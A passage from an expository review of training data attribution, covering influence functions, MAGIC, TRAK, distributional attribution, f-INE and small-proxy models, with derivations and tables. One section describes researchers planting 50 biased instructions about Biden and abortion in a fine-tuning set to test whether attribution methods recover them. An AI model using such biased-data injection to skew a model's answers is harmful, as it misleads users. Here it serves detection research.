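| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

For the image models, the two errors are tiny compared with the three gaps. They are larger for the transformer, the only language model in the experiment, where the linearisation error is about a sixth of the proximity gap. The five figures in each row do not add up to the total discrepancy because changes in different directions can partly cancel.

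The correlations follow the same pattern. For a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss was 0.01 for retraining from a cold start, 0.35 for retraining from a warm start and 0.99 for the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. The weakest correlation with the PBRF was 0.52, for LeNet. For logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum, Bae and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with ordinary retraining.

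These warm-start correlations are mostly lower than those Basu and colleagues reported, perhaps because Bae and colleagues removed random examples rather than the highest-scoring ones. Random examples usually have smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from noise. The groups also disagree about how closely warm-start results match those of retraining from scratch. Basu and colleagues found them similar, while Bae and colleagues often found a large gap.

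Another test supports the idea that longer training distorts the usual comparison. Bae and colleagues continued training from the finished weights twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and subtracted one result from the other. This raised the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.44 to 0.92 on Energy, a small regression dataset.

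The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss, although part of it may be the random divergence between runs that Summers and Dinneen observed. Whether a model would have made a false statement if its developer had left out a certain document is a question about a cold start, and influence functions barely predicted the results of cold-start retraining for the MNIST network.

### Uses of a local answer

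The PBRF is still useful for some purposes. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their MNIST training images and ranked every image by its effect on its own loss. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on What Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa and colleagues (2023) corrected wrong predictions by taking a few further training steps on influential examples. Both uses require only that the scores describe how the finished model responds to small changes.

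Grosse and colleagues also adopted the PBRF as the target for their language-model scores. A high score in their work therefore means that the finished model's answer is sensitive to the document. It is weaker evidence of how a model trained without the document would answer. Many outside users of open models have the finished model but no record of its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) propose a similar standard for this situation in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They measure the model's sensitivity to a training example by training it further, with adjustments and averaging.

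Still, changing the question does not remove all the error. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) found that a rescaled formula made significantly better predictions than the standard one on a range of real datasets. This suggests that some of the mismatch comes from the estimates themselves.

### Differentiating through one training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) returned to the original question of what would happen without certain training examples, but asked it about a single repeatable run. They fixed the initial weights and the data order so that the same data always produce the same network. They call this single-model data attribution.

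Their reason is a standard decomposition of the prediction error. Let *f* be the outcome of training on a given dataset, which varies with the seed, and let *f̂* be a method's prediction. Then

E[(*f̂* − *f*)²] = (*f̂* − E[*f*])² + E[(*f* − E[*f*])²]

where E is the average over seeds. A better method can reduce the first term. The second is the variance between runs, and no method can reduce it by examining the data. In a fully repeatable run the second term is zero, so a perfect prediction becomes possible.

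MAGIC gives every training example a weight *w*ᵢ, normally 1, which multiplies the example's gradient whenever training uses it. The final loss on a query is then a function *f*(*w*) of these weights. The influence of example *i* is the derivative of *f* with respect to *w*ᵢ, taken through the whole of training. The predicted loss after removing a set of examples is the original loss minus the sum of their influences.

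The computation runs backwards through training, starting with the gradient of the query's loss at the final weights. At the last update, it computes how each example in the batch affected the loss through that update, then carries the gradient back to the state before the update. It repeats this for every earlier update and adds up each example's contributions.

A model with a single weight shows why the later updates matter. Suppose the weight starts at 0, a step on example A adds 1 to it, and a step on example B halves it. If A comes first, the weight goes to 1 and then to 0.5. Without A it would have stayed at 0, so A's effect on the final weight is 0.5. TracIn would count the full change of 1 as A's effect, because it does not track how later steps alter earlier changes. MAGIC multiplies that change by one half to account for B's step and gets 0.5.

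Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), keeping the seed fixed in every retraining run. When they left out a random 1% of the data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on instructions. For this model, MAGIC reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which the other two methods got wrong by orders of magnitude.

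Some of this difference comes from what the older methods estimate, rather than from errors in their estimates. TRAK averages over models to predict a typical new run, and EK-FAC estimates the finished model's local response, so neither is designed to predict the outcome of retraining one particular run. MAGIC also becomes less accurate when more of the data is missing, for example 20%, because its straight-line prediction holds less well further from the original dataset.

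The method also has a more restrictive condition, which is that training must respond smoothly to the data weights, so that doubling a small change in a weight roughly doubles the change in the result. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to use modified ones. Their results therefore do not show that ordinary training is equally predictable. Schioppa and colleagues found that an influence function's predictive power fades as training goes on, even without randomness, because the model's parameters when trained with the example increasingly differ from those when trained without it.

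For Gemma-2B, the scores cover only the fine-tuning data, not the much larger pretraining corpus. Each query also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce the compute per query by recovering the influences for many queries at once.

### Estimation error and real variation

Even perfect scores can differ between seeds. In the one-weight model, suppose a second run takes the step on B first. Halving the starting weight of 0 leaves it at 0, and the step on A then raises it to 1. A perfect score for A is therefore 1 in this run and 0.5 in the first run. Ilyas and Engstrom did not compare MAGIC's scores across seeds, so their results do not show how large such differences are in real networks. They do note that averaging perfect scores over many seeds would give a perfect prediction for the typical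 run.

An influence score from one run therefore has three parts: the example's average effect over runs, the way its true effect in this run departs from that average, and the error in the estimate. Let *M*, *V* and *E* be the variances of these parts across the training examples. If the parts are unrelated and the last two are independent between runs, the expected correlation between the scores from two runs is

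*M* / (*M* + *V* + *E*)

With *M* = 1, *V* = 1 and *E* = 2, the correlation is 0.25. A perfect method would remove *E* and raise the correlation to 0.5, but no higher, because the remaining disagreement between the runs is real. Adding a shared bias with a variance of 2 to both runs' perfect scores would raise the correlation to 0.75 but make the scores less accurate.

A low correlation between seeds, like the one Karthikeyan and Søgaard found for influence functions on MNIST, does not show which part is responsible. Averaging over seeds does not separate the parts either, because it reduces both *V* and the independent part of *E*. Basu and colleagues found that the accuracy of their estimates varied little when they changed the initial weights of two small MNIST networks. The level of error was therefore fairly constant, but the true effects could still have differed from one network to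 the next.

Separating estimation error from real variation takes two experiments. The first keeps the run fixed and compares its scores with the results of retraining that same run, which measures estimation error. The second changes the seed and compares scores that have already passed the first test, which measures real variation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues study real variation by treating the outcome of training as a distribution. For a proxy model, better attribution methods can reduce only the estimation error. If a document affects the proxy and the target differently, even perfect scores for the proxy would be wrong for the target.

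## Treating influence as a distribution over training runs

Some researchers ask how a training example changes the distribution of models that a training procedure can produce, not just how it changed one model.

### Scores as random variables

Nguyen and colleagues treat the weights at the end of training as a sample from a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data. Removing an example changes the posterior. The leave-one-out effect is then the loss of a model drawn from the new posterior minus the loss of a model drawn from the old one. Since both draws are random, the effect has a mean and a variance.

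To estimate these, they trained each network ten times with the example and ten times without it, saving the weights after each of the last five passes through the data, which gave 50 samples from each posterior. They then used a t-test to check, for every pair of a training and a test image, whether the mean effect differed from zero by more than the noise. The three-class MNIST digits had 135,000 such pairs.

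Their finding that initial weights matter more than batch composition comes from two sets of runs. Each run in the first set started from new initial weights, while all runs in the second started from the same weights and differed only in how the training images were grouped into batches. For a two-layer convolutional network on the digits, the leave-one-out effects had an average p-value of 0.331 with new initial weights and 0.025 with new batches. The gap was smaller on the photographs, where the average was 0.692 with new initial weights and the paper gives both 0.487 and 0.623 for new batches.

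These p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as exact probabilities. In a well-calibrated test, images with no effect would have an average p-value of 0.5, so 0.692 is suspiciously high. The test also treats all 2,500 pairings of the two sets of 50 models as independent, although each model appears in 50 of them.

The average p-value did not change consistently with dataset size. On the digits, it rose from 0.058 with 30 training images to 0.714 with 90, then fell to 0.374 with 180. With all 60,000 MNIST digits, it was 0.761 in a sample of 1,000 pairs. On the photographs, it fell from 0.665 with 100 images to 0.543 with 300, then rose again. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset allows more varied batches, which adds noise, until the effects of individual images become so small that their variance shrinks too. But smaller effects alone would not lower the p-value,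 which depends on the ratio of effect to noise.

The evidence on model size is weaker than it first appears. In the paper's comparison on the digits, the average p-value rises from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer. The comparison is meant to vary only the batches, but the paper's full results list the three-layer runs as having new initial weights. The two-layer network averaged 0.331 with new initial weights, so the third layer made little difference on the digits, and it made none on the photographs.

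The transformer shows a larger change, but model size may not be the cause. The researchers trained only small layers added to a pretrained model, with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network. The transformer also differed from that network in architecture and pretraining. Either smaller effects or more noise can produce a high p-value.

Some pairs of images had consistent effects in every experiment with convolutional networks, but almost none did with the transformer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. Finding them through retraining takes many runs, but methods that need less computation may help. The standard deviations of influence-function and gradient dot-product scores correlated well with those of the leave-one-out effects, though the means did not. A method may therefore identify unstable effects even if its estimates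 of the effects are wrong.

### Predicting the distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose distributional training data attribution, which predicts how the distribution of models produced by a training procedure would change if an example were removed from the data. The example's influence is the difference between the distributions of some output, such as the loss on a query, with and without that example. One can measure this difference by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one must move the probability to turn one distribution into the other.

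A document can change the spread of the outputs across runs without changing their mean. Suppose that with a certain document in the data, the model from every run gives the right answer a probability of 0.5. Without the document, half the models give it 0.1 and half give it 0.9. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so the document's average effect is zero, but removing it would change the probability by 0.4 in every model.

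Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression task with artificial data. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find digits whose removal should reduce the variance of an output while barely changing its mean, and retraining confirmed this.

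They also left out a random tenth of the training data 20 times, training 50 networks each time, and ranked the 20 omissions by their measured effects. On MNIST, the top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by change in variance overlapped by 11% on average, about what chance would give. The overlap between the rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance was 54%. Variance estimates from 50 networks are typically off by about 20%, so noise may partly explain the 11% overlap.

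One method predicts how removing an example would change the distribution of trained models, without retraining them. It trains many models on the full data, estimates how each model's final weights would shift if the example were missing, and applies that shift. The shifted models are a sample from the predicted distribution. In a test on concrete-strength data, their outputs were closer to those of retrained models than the original models' outputs were.

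### Influence functions as a limit

The most accurate method Mlodozeniec and colleagues used to estimate the shift is unrolled differentiation, which differentiates the final weights through every training step. They compute the derivative forwards, alongside training, while MAGIC computes the same kind of derivative backwards, starting from the query.

Let *r*ₜ be the derivative of the weights at step *t* with respect to how far the experimenter reduces the example's weight in the loss. If every step uses the whole dataset, the derivative changes as follows:

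*r*ₜ₊₁ = *r*ₜ − η(*H*ₜ*r*ₜ − *g*ₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, *H*ₜ is the Hessian at the current weights, and *g*ₜ is the gradient of the example's loss. In ordinary training, *H*ₜ and *g*ₜ come from the current batch, so the example contributes a gradient only when it is in the batch.

Each step adds some of the example's gradient to *r*, while the Hessian term shrinks the shift from earlier steps. Once the weights settle at a minimum, *H* and *g* stop changing, and *r* approaches the value where the two terms balance, *Hr* = *g*. Solving for *r* gives *H*⁻¹*g*, the parameter shift in the influence function. For a single weight with a curvature of 2, a gradient of 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, *r* goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.72 and 0.98, and approaches 4/2 = 2.

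This derivation only requires each run to settle at some local minimum; the loss doesn't have to be convex or have a single minimum. Runs with different seeds may settle at different minima, each with its own Hessian and gradients, so exact influence functions can give different scores for different seeds.

The proof also requires the learning rate to shrink at a suitable rate and the run to last long enough. The example's gradient at the minimum must have no component along flat directions, where the Hessian has no inverse. The formula then uses a pseudoinverse, which inverts only the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues, and these must not be arbitrarily close to zero. If the run instead approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the derivative can grow without limit.

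On the concrete data, the correlation between the predictions of influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached about 0.9 late in training, and it was higher with smaller learning rates. This result comes from small fully connected networks, and engineers often stop training larger models well before they reach a minimum. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared several methods with retraining, influence functions predicted changes in variance poorly, and only unrolled differentiation did well. A formula that shifts each finished model slightly also cannot represent runs that would have ended at a different minimum without the example.

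### Influence as a hypothesis test

When training is random, it may be unclear which of two examples is more influential. Panda and colleagues imagine two suspect training examples, A and B. Deleting A raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while deleting B raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. An engineer who trains only once would probably prefer to delete A, but one who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from deleting B.

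The f-influence of a training example is based on how easily someone could tell whether the example was in the data. Suppose a coin toss determines whether to leave it out. An observer sees only the trained model's loss on the query and must guess the result of the toss. A guessing rule has a false-alarm rate α, how often the observer says the example is missing when it was present, and a miss rate β, how often the observer says it is present when it was missing. The lowest possible β for each α gives a trade-off curve. The curves of two examples can cross, in which case neither example is more influential for every purpose.

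Training consists of many small steps, however, and a version of the central limit theorem applies to the evidence that accumulates over them. Under the theorem's assumptions, the curve approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ. A single number then describes the whole curve:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an observer would detect the removal 26% of the time if μ is 1 and 91% of the time if μ is 3. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

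Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of runs with the example and hundreds without it. The f-INE algorithm instead uses checkpoints from one run. At each checkpoint, it averages the dot products of the query's gradient with the gradients of a random batch that includes the example, then does the same for a random batch without it. To reduce the trend that successive checkpoints share, it subtracts values from an auxiliary model, which needs its own training run. It then calculates μ for every threshold that might separate the two sets of values and keeps the μ furthest from zero.

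The checkpoints come from different points in a single run, with the same initial weights and data order. They therefore show only how consistently the example's gradient mattered during that run. To examine whether this consistency predicts the example's effect under another seed, Panda and colleagues repeated a test on a language model with three seeds.

They added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to LIMA, a dataset for teaching language models to follow instructions, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on the result. They did the same for abortion. The biased data raised the share of negative answers to test questions by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, so a good method should rank the added instructions near the top.

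For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, averaged over the three seeds. The figure for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages gradient similarities over checkpoints, was 44%. LESS missed one instruction to write a story about Biden's childhood, where the answer turned mildly critical at the end. The two sets of gradient similarities had nearly the same mean, but only one had a long tail. f-INE's advantage mostly disappeared on images, where it and TracIn were almost equally good at finding mislabelled MNIST digits.

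The f-INE scores also varied less between seeds than the LESS scores. Their coefficient of variation, averaged over the full dataset, was 64% lower. The coefficient is the standard deviation of an instruction's score across seeds, divided by the absolute value of its mean.

This does not mean that f-INE's ranking was 64% more stable, because the coefficient can change when the ranking does not. Suppose an instruction scores 1 in one run and 3 in another, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. Adding 10 to every score in both runs lowers that coefficient to 0.08 without changing either ranking. f-INE may lower its coefficient in a similar way by keeping the value of μ furthest from zero, while LESS's averages can lie close to zero, which makes the coefficient very large. Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

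### How many runs an average needs

Averaging ordinary scores over several runs is simpler. The calculation that gave about 200 seeds for leave-one-out works for any method whose noise is independent between runs. Let *A* be the variance across documents of the part of the score that stays the same in every run, and *N* the variance of the part that changes. Two single runs then have a correlation of *r* = *A*/(*A* + *N*), and two separate averages of *k* runs have a correlation of

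*A* / (*A* + *N*/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The right-hand side follows from dividing the top and bottom by *A* + *N*, which turns *A* into *r* and *N* into 1 − *r*. Statisticians call this the Spearman–Brown formula. Solving it for *k* gives the number of runs needed for a target correlation *R*:

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

For the MNIST networks with different initial weights, Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured an *r* of 0.043 for leave-one-out and 0.782 for the checkpoint form of TracIn. The formula predicts these correlations between averages:

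| Runs in each average | Leave-one-out | TracIn, checkpoint form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 89 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A correlation of 0.8 takes about 89 runs for leave-one-out but only two for TracIn.

The table compares the formula's predictions with the correlations Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured on MNIST. Their test used averages of 20 networks and varied both initial weights and data order.

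| Method | Single networks | Predicted for averages of 20 | Measured for averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.238 | 0.86 | 0.595 |
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| TracIn, ideal form | 0.411 | 0.93 | 0.667 |
| TracIn, checkpoint form | 0.811 | 0.99 | 0.939 |
| Representer points | 0.896 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.759 | 0.98 | 0.960 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.929 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

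The formula works well for the most stable methods and is much too optimistic for the least stable ones. One likely reason is that the correlations are averages over 200 test images. If *r* were 0.476 for half of them and zero for the other half, the average would be 0.238, the same as for leave-one-out. Averaging 20 networks would raise *r* to 0.95 for the first half and leave it at zero for the second, for a mean of only 0.47. Occasional enormous scores may be another reason, especially for influence functions. The estimate of 89 runs is therefore more likely too low than too high.

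Leave-one-out effects can still become measurable with enough runs. On the concrete data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared effects predicted by unrolled differentiation with the results of retraining and found a correlation near zero for single runs. The correlation approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, even though the models with and without the example had unrelated seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out is noisy but not meaningless. The predictions must have contained real information about the average effects, which the noise in single runs had hidden.

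### Why ensembles help TRAK

Averaging can also make scores more accurate. Suppose the scores from one model have a correlation of *c* with the examples' true average effects. Under the same assumptions, the correlation for an average of *k* models is

*c* √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

If *r* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.3, averaging ten models raises the correlation to 0.53, but averaging more can never raise it above 0.6. If *r* is 0.782, averaging can improve *c* by at most 13%. Averaging therefore helps unstable methods most, but it doesn't remove errors that every run shares.

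This helps explain why TRAK, which averages over an ensemble, could match methods that need thousands of trained models while using only a handful. The linear datamodeling score also favours averaging, because Park and colleagues compared the predictions with the mean output of five models per subset. The formula above gives only a rough estimate of the gain, since the linear datamodeling score is a rank correlation based on sums of influence scores.

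TRAK's ensemble averages out seeds, but Park and colleagues also trained its models on random subsets partly to handle duplicates better. If a subset contains only one of two identical examples, that example's effect no longer depends on whether the other copy could replace it. Summing the scores of related documents is another way to deal with duplicates and noise.

To save compute, TRAK can use several checkpoints from one run instead of separately trained models. These checkpoints share their initial weights and most of their training history, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Ten checkpoints should therefore reduce noise less than ten separate runs would, and agreement between them is weaker evidence that a score will stay similar with a new seed.

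### An average and a single deployed model

An average over many runs describes a training recipe, by which is meant the data, the architecture and the settings, but not the particular seed. A deployed closed model is one draw from its company's recipe. Even if an outsider knew that recipe and could average over unlimited runs, the result would not match the scores for that one model. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between the two would be

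*A* / √(*A*(*A* + *N*)) = √*r*

For the MNIST networks, scores averaged over other runs would correlate with the deployed model's scores at 0.21 for leave-one-out and 0.88 for the checkpoint form of TracIn. Scores from a single other run would correlate at only 0.04 and 0.78, so averaging helps, but it cannot recover what was specific to the deployed model's run.

The unlimited average could correlate with the document's true effects on the deployed model at more than √*r*, because some of the variation between runs is estimation error. In the earlier example, two runs correlate at 0.25 but perfect scores would correlate at 0.5. There √*r* is 0.5, while the unlimited average would correlate with the true effects on one model at √0.5, or about 0.71.

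In practice, an outsider can only average over several runs of an open model. This gives a better estimate of how documents affect models trained with the open recipe, but it doesn't reduce the difference between that recipe and the closed one.

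## Attribution with smaller models of the same kind

If influence scores from a small model also held for a larger one of the same design, researchers could avoid most of the computation. Many already use small models to choose training data for large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that this works, though its results are much better for whole datasets than for individual training examples.

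### Losses after training on ten datasets

In their language experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues used a large model with 760 million parameters and proxies as small as about 40 million. They trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so the smallest proxy had about 19 times fewer parameters than the large model and processed about 19 times less text. Training it therefore took about 370 times less compute.

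At each model size, they trained a separate model on each of ten datasets. Six datasets were each sampled from a single source, such as Wikipedia, books or scientific articles. The other four came from automatic methods for choosing useful text, one of which they ran in reverse to collect the text it rated most harmful. They measured every model's loss on six test sets. Each test set gives ten pairs of losses, with one small-model loss and one large-model loss per training dataset. R² is the share of the variation in the large models' losses that a straight line fitted to these pairs accounts for.

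| Test set | R², 57-million-parameter proxy (175 times less compute) | R², 40-million-parameter proxy (370 times less compute) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the right ending) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 | – |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD (questions about a given passage) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

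The larger proxy tracked the 760-million-parameter model closely on every test set except SQuAD. The smaller proxy did poorly on SQuAD. Khaddaj and colleagues report that it also did poorly on TriviaQA, but they give no R² for that test set. In the appendix, they describe the larger proxy as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute, so the exact size difference for the first column of results is uncertain.

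A proxy can be useful even if it cannot do the task. On HellaSwag and on COPA, another multiple-choice test, some small models did no better than random guessing, yet their losses correlated strongly with the large model's. This can happen because loss can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a small model gives the right ending a probability of 10% after training on one dataset and 20% after training on another, but gives a wrong ending 30% both times. Its answer is wrong in both cases, but its loss is 2.3 with the first dataset and 1.6 with the second, which can indicate which dataset would be better for a larger model.

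The ten datasets differ enormously, which makes a high R² easier to reach. Suppose the large model's loss equals the straight-line prediction plus an error of a fixed typical size. An R² of 0.99 means that the variance of the predictions is 99 times the variance of the errors. If the predicted losses had a tenth of the spread, their variance would be 100 times smaller and R² would be about 0.5. With a hundredth of the spread, R² would be about 0.01. Two corpora that differ in one document are far more alike than even those datasets would be. The errors might also shrink as datasets become more similar, which would keep R² high, but results from ten very different datasets cannot show whether this happens.

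The small and large models also trained on samples of the same ten datasets, so the experiment measures the effect of model size when the data are shared. It doesn't test a proxy trained on different text.

### Scores from narrow image classifiers

A second experiment comes closer to attribution because it removes groups of images from a single dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues picked four CIFAR-10 test photographs at random and made many reduced training sets for each. Some lacked up to a tenth of the training images, chosen at random, by influence score or by similarity to the photograph. Others lacked between a quarter and three quarters of the images in the photograph's class. The researchers trained eight narrow networks and eight wide ones on every reduced set and averaged, separately for each width, how strongly the networks favoured the right class. The narrow networks had about 64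 times fewer parameters, yet the R² between the narrow and wide averages was 0.97 to 0.99 for all four photographs. Averaging over eight networks removed much of the seed noise, and removing most of a class has a far larger effect than removing one image.

Their attribution experiment used TRAK on versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, that differed only in width. They adjusted each network to its width so that one learning rate suited them all, because an unsuitable learning rate can change how a small model ranks datasets. For each width, they computed scores from eight networks and used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to measure how well those scores predicted the widest network's outputs.

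On ImageNet, the widest network's scores reached an LDS of 0.21. The narrowest network, which the paper describes as 1,000 times smaller, reached 0.19. It therefore predicted the effect of random changes to the dataset almost as well as the widest network, using a tiny fraction of the compute. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the widest network.

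Two scores of about 0.2 give little evidence of whether the small and large networks agree on which images matter, because scores that low are compatible with almost any correlation between the two sets of predictions. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low LDS partly to the limits of current methods and partly to randomness in training. They acknowledge that better methods could change the trade-off between proxy size and accuracy.

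### Agreement on individual examples

The paper's appendix compares the score lists directly. For each test image, Khaddaj and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the scores of all the training images under models of two different widths, then averaged the correlations over test images. In the table, width 1 is the standard ResNet-18, and doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

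| Widths compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 and 1/8 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1/4 and 1/2 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.70 | – |
| 1 and 4 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 1/4 and 4 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 1/16 and 4 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

These correlations are much lower than the results for whole datasets. A network of width 1/4 is about 1,000 times smaller than one of width 8, which is near the size difference beyond which the LDS on CIFAR-10 fell sharply. But the two networks' scores had a correlation of only 0.33. A proxy can therefore predict the combined effect of thousands of images nearly as well as the target's own scores do, and still rank the individual images quite differently.

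Agreement depends on more than the size ratio. Each of the first five rows compares networks whose sizes differ by a factor of about four, but the correlation on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.26 for the narrowest pair to 0.70 for the widest. This may be because scores from narrow networks are noisier.

Noise cannot be the whole reason, however. If every width gave the same underlying scores plus independent noise, the correlation between two widths would be the product of two numbers, each measuring how reliable one width's scores are. Multiplying the correlation between widths 1/16 and 1/8 by the correlation between widths 4 and 8 would then give the same result as multiplying the correlation between 1/16 and 8 by the correlation between 1/8 and 4, because both products contain the same four numbers. On CIFAR-10 the first product is 0.26 × 0.70, or 0.18, and the second is 0.14 × 0.23, or 0.03. The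 calculation is rough because the correlations are averages over test images, but a gap this large suggests that the narrow networks share a pattern that the wide ones lack. The pattern could come from what the narrow networks learned or from errors that TRAK makes on all narrow networks.

Khaddaj and colleagues did not compare two sets of networks with the same width but different seeds, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement in any row comes from size. If two sets of the widest networks also had a correlation of about 0.7, the 0.70 between widths 4 and 8 would be as high as anyone could expect.

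Agreement between language models was lower still. The scores of a 125-million-parameter model and the largest model, with 760 million parameters, had a Spearman correlation of 0.16 for LAMBADA and 0.054 for SQuAD. Even the 350-million-parameter model's scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.089 with those of the largest model.

These figures probably exaggerate the differences between the models. Khaddaj and colleagues used only three models of each size and trained each on a different random subset of the text. They ranked 80 million text samples, most of which must have had almost no effect on either test set, so much of the order is likely to be noise. They also measured influence on average performance over a whole test set, not on one answer. They report no top-k overlap for these lists, so we can't tell from the correlations how well the models agreed on the most influential texts.

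Scores from a single model can also have a low correlation when they are computed in different ways. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of computing scores with K-FAC, the version of EK-FAC without the corrected eigenvalues, on one language model. Two of them compress the gradients and had Spearman correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 with each other. The third scores queries in batches and simplifies their gradients, and its correlations with the other two ranged from 0.20 to 0.75. The test used only 16 pairs of queries for each of four grammatical patterns. Still, it means that a correlation of 0.2 between two models does not prove that they learned from different documents.

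### Choosing training data with a small model

Despite the low correlations, small language models were useful for choosing training data. Khaddaj and colleagues used DsDm, which averages TRAK scores over many example questions from a task and keeps the text with the best averages. They computed the scores on models with 125, 350 and 760 million parameters, then trained a new 760-million-parameter model on each selection.

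Text selected using any of the models' scores gave much better results than random text on both SQuAD and LAMBADA. The benefit began to fall only when the proxy was trained with about four times less compute than the large model. That gap is much smaller than the factors of 175 and 1,000 in the other experiments, but even the 125-million-parameter proxy, trained with about 34 times less compute, clearly beat random selection.

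A calculation helps to reconcile this with a rank correlation of 0.054 on SQuAD. The 760-million-parameter model trains on about 7.5 million of the 80 million text samples, or 9%. If both models' scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.054, the proxy's top 9% would average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on its own scores and about 0.1 above the mean on the large model's scores. A random selection of the same size would typically average within 0.0004 standard deviations of the mean. The proxy's selection would therefore be reliably better than a random one, although it would share only about 11% of its texts with the large model's selection, compared with 9% by chance.

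The same calculation predicts that the large model's selection would be more than 18 times better than the proxy's, measured by the large model's scores. The proxy did better in practice than this suggests. The two models' scores may have agreed more on the top texts than on the rest, or both lists may have been noisy estimates of similar effects. In either case, a small model's success at selecting millions of texts is weak evidence that it can identify the text behind one answer.

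The same kind of text may also have helped models of different sizes. Khaddaj and colleagues printed one randomly chosen sample from the most helpful texts for SQuAD at each size. These were a transcript of questions and answers about reincarnation, a quiz about Australia and a list of questions about a city council. SQuAD consists of questions and answers, so text in this format could plausibly help. But the further samples were much more mixed, and included a company announcement and a post about Disneyland.

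### Word matches and themes

Other experiments suggest that the kind of text with the highest scores can change with model size. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues compared influential sequences for models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. These sequences often just shared words with the query for the smallest model, but were more often related to the query's subject for the largest.

In one query, a user asked an AI assistant for false answers, and the assistant jokingly named Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, mentioning the band Nickelback and a game called ball-in-a-cup. All of the top 50 sequences for the 810-million-parameter model contained keywords like these and otherwise had little to do with the query. The top 50 for the 52-billion-parameter model included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

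The difference was similar for reasoning tasks. One query was a school maths problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. A top sequence for the smallest model was a legal text about clips that should have held up an elevator, while the top sequence for the largest was a worked trigonometry problem. In a programming query, Grosse and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in a search algorithm with single letters. An influential sequence for the smallest model repeated those letters, while the third-ranked sequence for the largest was the same algorithm in another programming language, with its usual names.

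They also tested whether influence carried over between languages. For each model, they took the ten most influential English sequences for two English queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same sequences against the translations. The sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. A small proxy could therefore miss English sources for a larger model's answer in Korean.

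Model size mattered less for simple facts. When the query was to complete a sentence about how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model had a top sequence that named the Consumer Price Index. Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 sequences for such queries often contained the necessary information at every model size. A small model may therefore be more useful for finding the sources of a fact than the sources of a joke or a method of reasoning.

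This evidence consists mainly of examples that the researchers chose and interpreted. They did not report how many sequences the models' lists had in common. In the maths example, they skipped five sequences for the small model that just repeated a word, and in the programming example, they showed the third-ranked sequence for the large model because it was interesting. The contrast is clear in the cases they described, but they did not measure how often it occurs.

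### Sentences that state a fact

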